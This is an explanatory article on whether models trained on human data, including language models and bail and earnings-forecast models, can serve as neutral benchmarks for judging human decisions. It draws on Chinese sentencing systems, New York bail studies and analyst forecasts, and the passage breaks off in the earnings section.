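# Can models trained on human data serve as neutral benchmarks for judging human judgement?

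## What a benchmark for judgement is and what models learn from people

Courts, firms and researchers increasingly use statistical models and language models to check human judgement. The model produces its own estimate or verdict for a case, and a large gap between that and a person's decision counts as a sign that the person went wrong. Many of these models learned from records of past human decisions or from text that people wrote.

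Criminal courts in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China, use such a check. *China* (2025), a University of Oxford profile of AI in the country's criminal justice system, describes a platform at the Jiangsu High People's Court that predicts a sentence from the case file and calculates how far the judge's actual sentence deviates from the prediction. If the deviation exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. The court developed an early-warning system of this kind with a law school. The school's announcement of a 2018 prize for the system, *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted*, states that it learns from past judgments and that many local courts in the province already used it. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork on Chinese courts that judges must justify a deviation to the court's leadership before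 they can proceed.

A Chinese study of the same method, *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-assisted judicial decision-making"), shows roughly how the prediction works. The researchers fitted four neural networks to 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges. The networks predict the sentence from two passages of the written judgment, the court's findings of fact and its considerations. The gap between the predicted and actual sentence is then used to identify abnormal cases. This is slightly odd because the judge being checked wrote the text the model uses to make its prediction.

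Suppose the model predicts a three-year sentence and the judge gives one year. The comparison shows that the judge's sentence differs from those other judges gave in cases described in similar words, but it doesn't yet show that the sentence was wrong, because the other judges may have been too harsh all along. The general question is whether a model that learned from people can be a fair reference point for judging people, and if so, for which of their errors.

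### Judgements, errors and benchmarks

A judgement is a person's or a model's estimate, forecast, verdict or choice in a given case. A benchmark is the reference point someone compares that judgement with to call it good or bad. Benchmarks can be normative or descriptive, and the two are easy to confuse in practice. A normative benchmark gives the judgement the person should have made, such as the true total of an invoice. A descriptive benchmark gives what people typically judge in such a case. The Jiangsu prediction is descriptive, and a court that demands a justification from every judge who departs from it is using it as if it were normative.

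Bias is error that leans in one direction on average over many cases, such as a court's tendency to give sentences for theft that are too long. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same or equivalent cases, as when two judges, or one judge on two different mornings, give different sentences for the same offence. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical treatment of review panels and hiring pipelines, counts any error that stays with an evaluator from case to case as bias, including harshness that no colleague shares. Arbuzov notes that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors instead class that personal harshness as noise, because it makes judgements vary across the whole group of judges. Kahneman's usage is more convenient for models that learn from many judges at once.

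Averaging many people's judgements reduces noise, since one judge's harsh morning offsets another's mild one. An error that everyone shares remains in full, and errors that evaluators share only in part shrink only in part. Arbuzov considers the part of the bias that varies between evaluators, with variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two of them. The average over k evaluators then has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], which cannot fall below ρσ² however large k becomes. At ρ = 0.9, twelve evaluators with similar training reduce this bias about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while the noise in their average falls to 0.29 of one member's. A model fitted to half a million judgements resembles a very large panel of this sort, so its estimates will be steady, but that is not evidence that they are right.

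### What "neutral" can mean

People who call a model neutral may mean that it has no stake in the case. A sentencing model has no personal tie to the defendant and no career that could benefit from the decision. This has some value, since legal systems work hard to remove judges with an interest in the case. But any formula, including a bad one, also lacks a stake, and this lack does not extend to the people who commission and configure the model. Luo observes that in the Chinese systems internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as a "similar case", and argues that reforms presented as neutral innovations tighten control over judges.

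"Neutral" can also mean treating like cases alike. Chinese court policy has a slogan for this, which China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) explains as requiring judges to use criteria consistent with those in cases already concluded. A fixed statistical model meets this requirement almost by construction, because identical inputs give identical outputs. But a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. If the judges in the data added six months for defendants without a fixed address, the model will add six months for every such defendant.

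The direction of a benchmark's errors matters most. Let t be the correct sentence in a case. A judge gives t + b + e, where b is the bias that judges share and e is the judge's own departure from colleagues. The model gives t + m, where m is the model's bias, so the gap between judge and model is (b − m) + e. If the model has fully absorbed the shared bias, m equals b and the gap is just e. Comparing judges with such a model reveals their individual departures very well but cannot reveal the bias they share.

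A model that has learned a bias most judges share can miss that bias and also make an accurate judge look wrong. Suppose the correct sentence is 24 months, but judges usually give 30 and the model has learned 30. Measured against the model, a judge who gives 24 months deviates by 6 months, while one who gives 30 doesn't deviate at all.

For catching bias, a benchmark is neutral when its errors neither lean the same way as the errors it is meant to detect nor favour one party. Neutrality therefore depends on what the benchmark is used for. A model that is as harsh on theft as judges generally are may still work well for finding a judge who is harsher on Mondays, but not for testing whether judges are too harsh on theft. Examining the model alone will not show which use is sound.

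### What training makes a model report

Whether m equals b depends on the data and the training objective. Models that output probabilities usually learn by minimising log loss. For each training case, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when it is near zero.

Take all the cases that look alike to the model, and suppose that the recorded answer is "yes" in a fraction p of them. If the model assigns "yes" the probability q, its average loss over these cases is

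L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p. A model that minimises expected log loss therefore reproduces the frequencies of its training source, conditional on the features available to it, whether or not the recorded answers were correct.

Suppose judges jail 60 of 100 defendants who are awaiting trial and look alike on paper, and that 20 of the 100 would have missed their court date if all had been released. A choice-trained model is fitted to what people decided or answered, in this case "jailed" or "released", so it learns a 0.6 probability of jail. An outcome-trained model is fitted to what later happened, in this case "missed court" or "came to court". It would learn a 0.2 probability of missing court if all 100 outcomes could be observed,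 but in reality they can't be, because a jailed defendant has no chance to miss the date. If the choice-trained model predicted 0.2 instead, its average loss, in natural logarithms, would be 1.05 rather than the 0.67 available at 0.6, and further training would move it back towards 0.6.

Only 20 people in the group would have missed court, so at least 40 of the 60 in jail would have turned up. The choice-trained model contains no information about this. If its user rounds 0.6 to the more likely answer, the model recommends jailing all 100, and the 40 releases look like errors.

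The outcome-trained model gives some reason to question the jailings but doesn't settle whether they were right. Its figure of 0.2 becomes a normative benchmark only when someone adds a view about how bad a missed date is compared with a spell in jail. If a court regards a missed date as three times as bad, it should jail only defendants whose risk is above one in three, and so should release these defendants. If it regards a missed date as ten times as bad, the threshold falls to one in ten and it should jail them all.

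Real models only approach this perfect minimum. They have limited data and capacity, and they make some mistakes they did not learn from people. A model's error may therefore reflect an inherited bias, which it has because the people who produced its training data had it, or a capability gap, which means it cannot work out the answer, whatever people do. The two can look the same in the model's output.

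### How a language model is trained, and where people come in

A language model is first trained to predict human-written text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The log-loss argument applies to this stage, called pretraining. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family whose developers published the data from every stage. It reports a first pass over up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources and including a big collection of scientific PDFs, and a second pass over 100 billion tokens that concentrates on mathematics, code and general knowledge.

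Models pick up many human habits at this stage, but the corpus is more than a record of human judgements like the Chinese sentencing data. It contains forum posts by people who overrate the danger of flying, as well as accident statistics and textbooks on why people overrate it. The frequencies that the model reproduces depend on the preceding text, so a casual prompt and a technical one may well draw out different answers to the same question. Developers can make some corrections even at this stage by choosing what text goes in, as they did in the second pass for Olmo 3.

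Developers next tune the model on example answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as further training with the same likelihood loss on a much smaller, curated set of demonstrations, which shapes how the model responds more than what it can do. In the standard account in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people write these ideal answers and the model learns to imitate them, including the writers' habits. Careful writers can equally well demonstrate the right way to treat a misleading question. The writer is now often another model. For example, the tuning data for Olmo 3 include synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning. This makes the human influence less direct, but it may remain.

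In the human rating stage, people compare answers. Usually, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, lists selecting preferred answers among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve the company's models. Raters can remove errors they recognise, but an error they share will look to them like a good answer, so the training favours it rather than just copying how often people make it.

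The last stage of training uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass a test. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing this method over human ratings because every prompt in the data allowed an unambiguous check. This avoided the need for a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal. This stage has the best chance of correcting human errors, since a wrong answer gets no reward even if most people would have given it. But the method "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). It also needs a program that can check the answer, and there isn't one for whether a criminal sentence is fair, which is the sort of question for which people want a benchmark.

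In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested how much pretraining and finetuning each contribute to a model's cognitive biases. They tuned each of two open models on its own example answers and, separately, on the other's, repeated every run with three random seeds, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same tuning data, which suggests that pretraining is the main source. The models were small and are now old, and the experiment did not include the kind of large-scale training on checkable tasks that came later.

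Later stages of training change behaviour in a consistent direction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pretrained models with their tuned counterparts as predictors of 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games of several rounds. The pretrained model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The tuned models predicted better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in choices between lotteries, by about two to one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model towards the conduct people endorse and away from what they do once they have a history with an opponent and start to retaliate. A tuned model is therefore a poorer descriptive benchmark for repeated dealings between people, but this doesn't make it a normative benchmark, because the conduct people endorse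 can be mistaken.

There is little evidence so far that training on checkable tasks improves judgement more widely. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before they answer, with matched models that do not, on 30 managerial decisions designed to provoke bias. The reasoning models were no less susceptible to it. The study cannot rule out a modest benefit, because it used so few decisions and its models date from 2025.

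Not every human-looking error in a model comes from humans. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists human text, human raters and the model's architecture as sources of cognitive bias. Most language models process each word with access only to the words before it, which can make the order of information affect the model's answer whatever the training data contain.

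### Four human biases

Psychologists have catalogued a great many biases. Four of them come up repeatedly in the dispute about benchmarks.

Anchoring happens when a number that a person has just seen pulls their later estimate towards it. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, give the example of someone who reads that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates and must then guess the state's population. A guess in the hundreds of thousands shows anchoring, since more than 20 million people live there.

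A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by wording the same facts differently. For example, a patient may accept a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate but hesitate when the same treatment is described as having a 10% mortality rate.

*CogBias* (2026) defines base-rate neglect as ignoring prior probabilities when given diagnostic information. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants will miss court, and a warning sign appears in 80% of those who will miss it and 20% of those who will not. The sign then appears in 16 people from each group, so a defendant who shows it has a 50% chance of missing court. Someone who neglects the base rate will estimate the chance at nearer 80%.

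Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Knipper and colleagues offer a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average. Taking the sure coins fits loss aversion, but a plain dislike of risk would lead to the same choice.

Professional training does not protect against all of these. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites controlled experiments that found anchoring, framing effects and the base-rate fallacy in jurors or professional judges, whose decisions a sentencing model learns from.

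Researchers disagree about how to address this. Some economists have used models trained on outcomes to test bail decisions and earnings forecasts. Others argue for models of typical human choices, which can identify individuals who depart from their colleagues. A bolder argument favours language models on the grounds that they apply legal rules more consistently than judges do. Critics reply that language models share the biases in question. Others would use formal criteria instead of a model, such as whether a person's judgements agree with one another or with the facts. Chess offers a rare chance to compare a benchmark made from human games with one made without them.

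## Models trained on outcomes: judging bail decisions

A model trained on what defendants did after release might reveal an error that all judges make, which a model trained on the judges' decisions cannot do. Suppose judges everywhere overestimate the risk of defendants who face a serious charge but have a clean record. Those they release will come to court more often than the judges' caution implies, and a model trained on outcomes will learn this from attendance records. The model will make errors too, but there is no obvious reason for them to be in the same direction as the judges' errors.

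Economists have developed this argument most fully for bail decisions. In the United States, a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law requires the judge to base this decision on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released, not on guilt or punishment. In New York, during the years that the main studies cover, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. Their forecasts can therefore be checked against whether released defendants appeared in court.

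Sentencing has no such fact. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of bail, warns that it would be foolish to fault a sentence because a model predicted reoffending better than the judge did. A sentence also serves deterrence and retribution, which nobody has measured. So the study's method would not fix a system like the one in Jiangsu.

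### The New York model

Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants who came before New York City bail judges after arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final check, trained a model on 443,751 of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938. The model received the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any earlier missed court dates, but not race. It estimated the probability that the defendant would miss court, an outcome they call "crime" for short.

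The algorithm was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants into groups by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed a court date before, and assigns a risk to each group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. The training minimised log loss, so it differed from that of a model trained on choices only in the labels.

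The model's predictions were decent but not remarkable. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who came, it rated the one who missed court as riskier about 71% of the time. This doesn't show whether the model can improve on judges, since even a very accurate model would add nothing if judges already sorted defendants perfectly, and a poor one would help if they released people at random.

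For the riskiest 1% of defendants, the model predicted that 62.6% would miss court. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court, compared with 15.2% of all released defendants. The rates for released defendants involve no guesswork because the court recorded whether they appeared.

Releasing high-risk defendants still doesn't prove that a judge made a mistake. A judge who thinks jail before trial is terrible might release them knowing the risk. To rule that out, we need to know whether judges were also jailing less risky people, but there is no record of what jailed people would have done if released.

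### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decisions being judged determine which outcomes are recorded. In the earlier example, 100 defendants look alike on paper, and 20 of them would miss court if all were released. A judge jails 60 and releases 40.

| Judge's decision | Defendants | Would miss court | Would come to court | What the records show |
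|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 40 | 4 | 36 | 4 missed, 36 came |
| Jailed | 60 | 16 | 44 | Nothing |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 4 missed, 36 came, 60 unknown |

This judge has noticed something that is not on file, such as a gang tattoo (an example from Kleinberg and colleagues). As a result, only 10% of the people she released would miss court, against 27% of those she jailed. A model trained on the 40 people she released, 4 of whom missed court, estimates the risk at 10%. Because all 100 defendants look the same on file, the model assigns that risk to the 60 in jail too. Anyone who uses it to simulate releasing the whole group will predict 10 missed court dates, when the true number would be 20.

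Because the judge was good at her job, the model makes her look worse than she is. Human judgement has influenced the model even though nobody fitted it to human judgements. More data of the same kind won't correct this. The records alone show only that between 4 and 64 of the 100 would miss court, depending on how many of the 60 would.

### What lenient judges reveal

Researchers can get around this problem because judges differ in leniency, and which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is on shift. A lenient judge's releases therefore show what happens to some of the people a stricter judge would jail. If a second judge gets 100 defendants of the same kind and jails only 20, and 12 of the 80 she releases miss court, then between 12 and 32 of the 100 would have missed court had all been released, depending on what the 20 she jailed would have done. Four of the defendants the first judge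 released missed court, so between 8 and 28 of the 60 the first judge jailed would have missed it too, or 13% to 47%.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, where caseloads were similar on average, and divided them into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more. If this second group had chosen its extra detentions by starting with the defendants the model ranked riskiest, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did.

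The model's risk ranking could also be wrong. To check, the researchers took the defendants released by the most lenient judges and simulated jailing some of them, starting with those the model rated riskiest. All of these defendants had actually been released, so the researchers didn't have to guess how they would behave. Jailing an extra 6.6 in every hundred defendants this way would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed the same extra number but cut missed court dates by only 9.9%. Using the model's ranking, 2.8 extra detentions per hundred would have been enough to match that reduction.

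This comparison assumes that lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants, and that the people they release at any given level of predicted risk are equally risky on average. The second assumption would fail if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risk in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a model only on the most lenient judges' releases and using it to predict outcomes for defendants released by the other judges. If lenient judges had this skill, the predictions would have been too low, but they were about right.

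### The simulated gains

The figures usually quoted come from a broader simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and so releases some whom judges had jailed. Here the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes for those defendants, using the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. If the model releases as many people as the judges did, missed court dates fall by 24.7%. If it allows as many missed dates as the judges did, the share of defendants in jail falls from 26.4% to 15.4%, a drop of about 42%.

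Neither figure depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with time in jail. In each case, one quantity stays at the judges' level while the other improves, so a harsh court and a lenient one should both prefer the result. This is a clever way around the problem that a risk estimate alone can't determine whom to jail.

The estimate's weak point is the filled-in outcomes, so Kleinberg and colleagues tested a worst case in which every defendant whom the most lenient judges would jail is certain to miss court. Under that assumption, the reduction in missed dates keeps 58.3% of its size, leaving a gain of roughly 14%, and the reduction in jailing keeps 44.2%, leaving roughly 19%. The gains hold up this well because most of the benefit comes from jailing very risky people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. The simulation also assumes that judges follow the ranking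 exactly, so its gains are an estimate of the possible improvement rather than a forecast.

Logistic regression, a much simpler technique, also beat the judges, though the boosted trees gained about 25% more. The researchers found a similar pattern among 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large US counties between 1990 and 2009. Releasing defendants according to the model's predictions would, by their estimate, have meant 18.8% less crime at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same crime rate. But those records don't identify the judge, so the researchers couldn't run the checks that rely on judges' leniency.

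### Noise that judges treat as signal

Kleinberg and colleagues then looked for the cause. They trained another model on the judges' own decisions to predict what a judge would usually do with a given file, then simulated jailing defendants in the order this "predicted judge" would. With the same 6.6 extra detentions per hundred defendants, the simulation cut missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the second fifth of judges.

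The researchers conclude that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. The real judge has the whole file and also sees the defendant's manner, clothes and supporters in the room. If these extra impressions helped, the real judge should outperform the predicted judge. The predicted judge's advantage does not come only from averaging over many people, because models fitted to one judge's cases at a time also outperformed the real decisions.

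Some of the judges' error is systematic rather than noise. *Man and machine*, describing the published version of the study, reports that judges share a tendency to release high-risk defendants whose current charge is minor and to jail low-risk ones whose current charge is serious. Detecting this pattern required court attendance records.

### Could any preferences explain the decisions?

Kleinberg and colleagues pool many judges and compare them with one ranking. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, objects that this works only if preferences are the same for all judges and all defendants, and if no judge has better private information than another. He instead asks whether there is any set of preferences and private information under which a given judge's decisions make sense. He speaks of a systematic prediction mistake only if there is none.

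The test rests on a simple piece of reasoning. A judge who weighs missed dates against needless detention has, in effect, a threshold τ. She jails a defendant whose risk, on everything she knows, is above τ, and releases one whose risk is below it. If her beliefs are accurate, the people she releases must miss court at an average rate no higher than τ, and the people she jails would have missed it at an average rate no lower than τ. This holds separately in every group to which she applies the same threshold. So for any two such groups g and h,

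miss rate among those released in g ≤ τ ≤ miss rate among those jailed in h.

We can't observe the rate at which jailed defendants would have missed court, but lenient judges' decisions give an upper limit for it. In the example above, at most 47% of the first judge's 60 jailed defendants would have missed court. Suppose she also releases some defendants with a long history of missed dates, and 55% of them miss court. Her threshold would have to be at least 55% to explain these releases and at most 47% to explain the jailings, which is impossible. She could have done better by her own standard by jailing some of the defendants with long histories and releasing some of the 60, however she feels about jail and whatever she noticed in the courtroom.

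Rambachan shows that a researcher can find such a contradiction only under two conditions. First, the researcher must commit to a limited list of characteristics that may shape a judge's preferences. If every recorded characteristic may shape them, each group has its own threshold and there is nothing to compare. Second, the researcher needs something like the differences in leniency to limit what the unseen outcomes could have been. Otherwise, perhaps every jailed defendant would have missed court and the judge has perfect foresight. If either condition fails, the researcher can explain any decisions without concluding that the judge made a mistake.

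He applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who had 243,118 between them. Groups of defendants with identical files would have been far too small, so he used a model trained on other judges' cases to sort the defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. He ran the test under four assumptions about which characteristics may affect a judge's preferences. Some of the 25 judges will fail by chance, so the last column corrects for that.

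| Preferences may depend on | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

At least 20% of these judges, then, made decisions that no accurate forecast could justify under the assumed preferences. The published version, Rambachan (2024), reports the same figure. The true share may be higher, because a judge who passes the test may still be making mistakes that there is too little data to detect.

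Where the estimates were informative, judges erred by acting as if the difference in risk between the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants were smaller than it is. The largest contradictions always involved the two lowest or two highest risk bands, and most of them concerned Black defendants.

This design is attractive because it uses the model only to choose which groups to compare, while recorded outcomes determine whether the judge passes. A bad or biased model would make the bands less distinct and the test less powerful, so more judges would pass. But a judge whose decisions were consistent would still fail only by chance.

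The same data also give a reason not to treat every departure from the model as an error. Rambachan simulated letting an algorithm decide only the cases in the extreme bands, and only for judges who had failed the test. This never did worse than the judges, and in some cases it raised his worst-case measure of social welfare by up to 20%. Letting the algorithm decide all of those judges' cases could lower that measure by as much as 25%, depending on how one weighs missed court dates against needless detention. The judges may well have known something useful about the cases in the middle of the range.

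### Other aims

The most serious objection is that judges may have goals the model doesn't account for, such as preventing violence even where the law mentions only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found that ranking defendants by their risk of missing a court date, while keeping the release rate the same, would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The model's ranking should therefore also have appealed to a judge who cared about violence.

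Judges might also be trying to avoid racial disparity in who is jailed. In the simulation, the share of detainees who were Black or Hispanic rose only slightly, from 88.9% under the judges to 90.1% under the model. The researchers could hold each group's share at or below the judges' level and still keep nearly all of the gain.

New York judges can also set a bail amount, and some risky defendants may have gone free only because the judge underestimated what they could pay. But among defendants released with no bail set, the riskiest 1% missed court at a rate of 59.2%.

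Aims that the data don't record are harder to deal with. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, discuss the example of family circumstances. These would distort the test's result only if the same circumstance made a defendant more likely to miss court and also made the judge think jail would do more harm, as could happen with a single parent who has no childcare. A judge who fails the test has therefore either predicted badly or cared about something that the researchers' assumptions exclude, and the data can't show which. Rambachan and Ludwig can show only that the finding holds under several different assumptions about what judges may care about. They also note that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results describe an earlier system.

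Kleinberg and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk and moved their decisions towards them, which they presumably wouldn't have done if they had already been achieving their own aims. This evidence seems rather weak, because people follow official guidance for many reasons, including the protection it offers if something goes wrong.

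### Facts that the data lack

Rambachan's test allows for any private information a judge might have, so the objection that judges see more than the file doesn't undermine the finding that a fifth of them err. But it does count against using the model to grade individual decisions. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, some of whom did better than the algorithm. The successful judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. What judges see in the courtroom can therefore help some and mislead others, and a benchmark that counted every departure from the algorithm as an error would penalise the best judges along with the worst.

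The same review also gives reasons for caution in generalising from New York. Most risk scores that courts use are simple points formulas, and the evidence on whether they outperform judges is mixed. In one study, the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own and overpredicted reoffending. Training on outcomes evidently does not guarantee that a model will forecast better than the person it is meant to check. Researchers have to show this for each model, accounting for the missing outcomes.

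In the first randomised field trial of such a score, which covered 1,891 cases, judges' error rates did not change significantly when they received the score, although they followed its advice 70% of the time. This is evidence against expecting the simulated gains from simply giving judges a score. It is weaker evidence against using the model as a benchmark, because a model can correctly identify judges' mistakes even if showing them its score doesn't reduce those mistakes.

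### When the outcome is a human decision

A model trained on outcomes is independent of human judgement only to the extent that the outcomes are. Missed court dates are nearly independent of it, but arrests are not, because a police officer has to decide to make each one.

Suppose 20 of every 100 released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 12 of the 20, but arrest only 6 in the second. A model trained on arrests learns a risk of 12% for the first neighbourhood and 6% for the second. Compared with the model, a judge who correctly treats the two alike looks too soft on the first and too hard on the second. The model has still inherited a bias, from the police instead of the judges. If judges share the police's view of the first neighbourhood, comparing their decisions with the model's predictions won't reveal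 their error.

*Man and machine* therefore recommends more confidence in studies that use missed court dates than in those that use arrests, because arrests depend more on how many officers a district has. Kleinberg and colleagues' main result for New York uses missed court dates. Their reassuring result about violent crime relies on arrests, as does much of the national replication, so both deserve more caution.

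### Measuring racial disparity without a risk model

Some questions can be answered without individual predictions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines how much of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York remains between people who pose the same risk. The raw gap can't show this, because the two groups may differ in risk. A risk model might help, but it could be racially biased itself.

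Their approach needs only one unknown number for each group, the average rate of misconduct if judges released everybody, so nobody has to determine which jailed defendants would have behaved well. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 Black defendants, and 14 of those 70 commit misconduct. If the group's average rate is 25%, then 75 of the 100 would have behaved well, and judges released 56 of them, or about 75%. Researchers can compare this with the same rate for white defendants, then repeat the comparison for defendants who would have misbehaved.

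Researchers can estimate the average because judges differ in leniency. Among judges who see similar defendants, they can measure how the misconduct rate of released defendants rises with the share released, then extend that trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. Arnold and colleagues concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates was disparate impact, meaning that judges released white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential at different rates, whatever the reason. In an October 2020 draft, they found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race as a clue to risk.

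Extending the line is the step that needs the most care, as Rambachan points out. In the earlier example, 10% of released defendants missed court when a judge released 40 in a hundred, and 15% did when a judge released 80. A straight line through these points reaches 17.5% at full release, but the true figure was 20%, because the last people a judge would release are the riskiest. This error shrinks as the most lenient judges come closer to releasing everyone. Where misconduct includes new arrests, uneven policing can also distort the estimate, as it can a model. Still, the method provides a benchmark for a court's treatment of two groups without relying on a model's predictions about individual defendants.

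Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) apply similar caution to the algorithm itself. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, they ask whether a decision rule already in use could be replaced by one that makes fewer errors for both of two groups without widening the gap in how often each group receives a given decision. Their method assumes nothing about why some outcomes are missing. If the existing rule can be improved in this way under every possible pattern of missing outcomes, they can construct a single replacement that is better under all of them. A court could then reject a poor benchmark without having to trust its judges' past release decisions or find a suitable set of lenient judges. However, the data will often be too limited to reject any rule.

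Liu and colleagues also give sharper results under the convenient assumption that people who look alike on paper are equally risky whether or not anyone saw their outcome. This is hard to accept for bail, because it implies that judges learn nothing useful in the courtroom. It would be false for the judge in the table above, whose jailed defendants were more than twice as likely to miss court as those she released. Liu and colleagues have yet to publish applications to real data.

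## Models trained on outcomes: judging earnings forecasts

Earnings forecasts are easier to check than bail decisions, because a company reports its earnings regardless of what anyone predicted, while bail records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Stock analysts, who mostly work for brokers, forecast a company's earnings per share (its profit divided by the number of shares), and the company publishes the actual figure months later. Researchers can check almost every forecast, although a few companies fail or merge before reporting, and accounting rules leave managers some discretion over the figure. If a model trained on outcomes can be a neutral benchmark in any field, it should be able to be one for earnings forecasts.

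A company's reported earnings can't show on their own that a forecast was bad, since a factory fire the day after a sensible forecast can make it wrong. Averaging the errors in thousands of forecasts reveals a bias, but only after the results are in and only for the group. A model could in principle show what a good forecast for one firm would be today, given what is publicly known.

### The random forest benchmark

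In the best-known attempt, *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) call their benchmark "statistically optimal" and "unbiased". It is a random forest that averages the forecasts of 2,000 decision trees. Each tree learns from a random 1% of the training data and can split it at most seven times in a row. Every month from 1986 to 2019, the researchers forecast each firm's earnings one, two and three quarters ahead and one and two years ahead. They trained the forest on the most recent year of data, or the most recent two years for the two-year forecasts.

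The inputs are the firm's last reported earnings, its share price and returns, 67 financial ratios, four measures of the wider economy and the analysts' own forecasts. The analysts' forecasts turned out to be the most important input. Van Binsbergen and colleagues include them because analysts have information that isn't in the accounts, and they expect the forest to use this information while correcting the bias that comes with it. They then define an analyst's bias for a given firm and month as

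bias = (analysts' forecast − model's forecast) / share price.

The table gives the averages they found. The first two columns of figures are in dollars per share.

| Horizon | Analysts minus actual | Model minus actual | Analysts minus model, as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.5% |
| Two quarters | 0.053 | −0.001 | 0.7% |
| Three quarters | 0.072 | 0.002 | 0.7% |
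| One year | 0.154 | 0.027 | 2.1% |
| Two years | 0.384 | −0.004 | 3.5% |

Analysts were too optimistic at every horizon, and more so the further ahead they looked. Their two-year forecasts averaged $1.77 a share, while actual earnings averaged $1.39. The model's average error was statistically indistinguishable from zero at every horizon.

Using human forecasts as an input doesn't by itself make the model biased. If analysts are always 10 cents too high, a model fitted to actual earnings will learn to subtract 10 cents. But this correction will be wrong if their bias changes. Suppose analysts were 10 cents too high last year and are 30 cents too high this year, during a stock market bubble. A model that has learned to subtract 10 cents will now be 20 cents too high, so the analysts will look only 10 cents too optimistic compared with it.

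Van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that a random forest approaches the best possible forecast as the amount of data grows without limit. That doesn't guarantee much about how close to optimal a forest's forecasts are when it learns from one year of company accounts.

### A trading profit that vanished

Van Binsbergen and colleagues also tested their benchmark in the stock market. If investors believe the analysts, they will pay too much for firms whose forecasts are too high, and those shares should do badly later. The researchers sorted shares into fifths by measured bias. Buying the fifth with the lowest bias and betting against the fifth with the highest earned an alpha (the return left after accounting for known sources of risk) of 1.54% a month, or about 20% a year. This looked like strong evidence that the benchmark could identify which forecasts were wrong before anyone knew the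 results.

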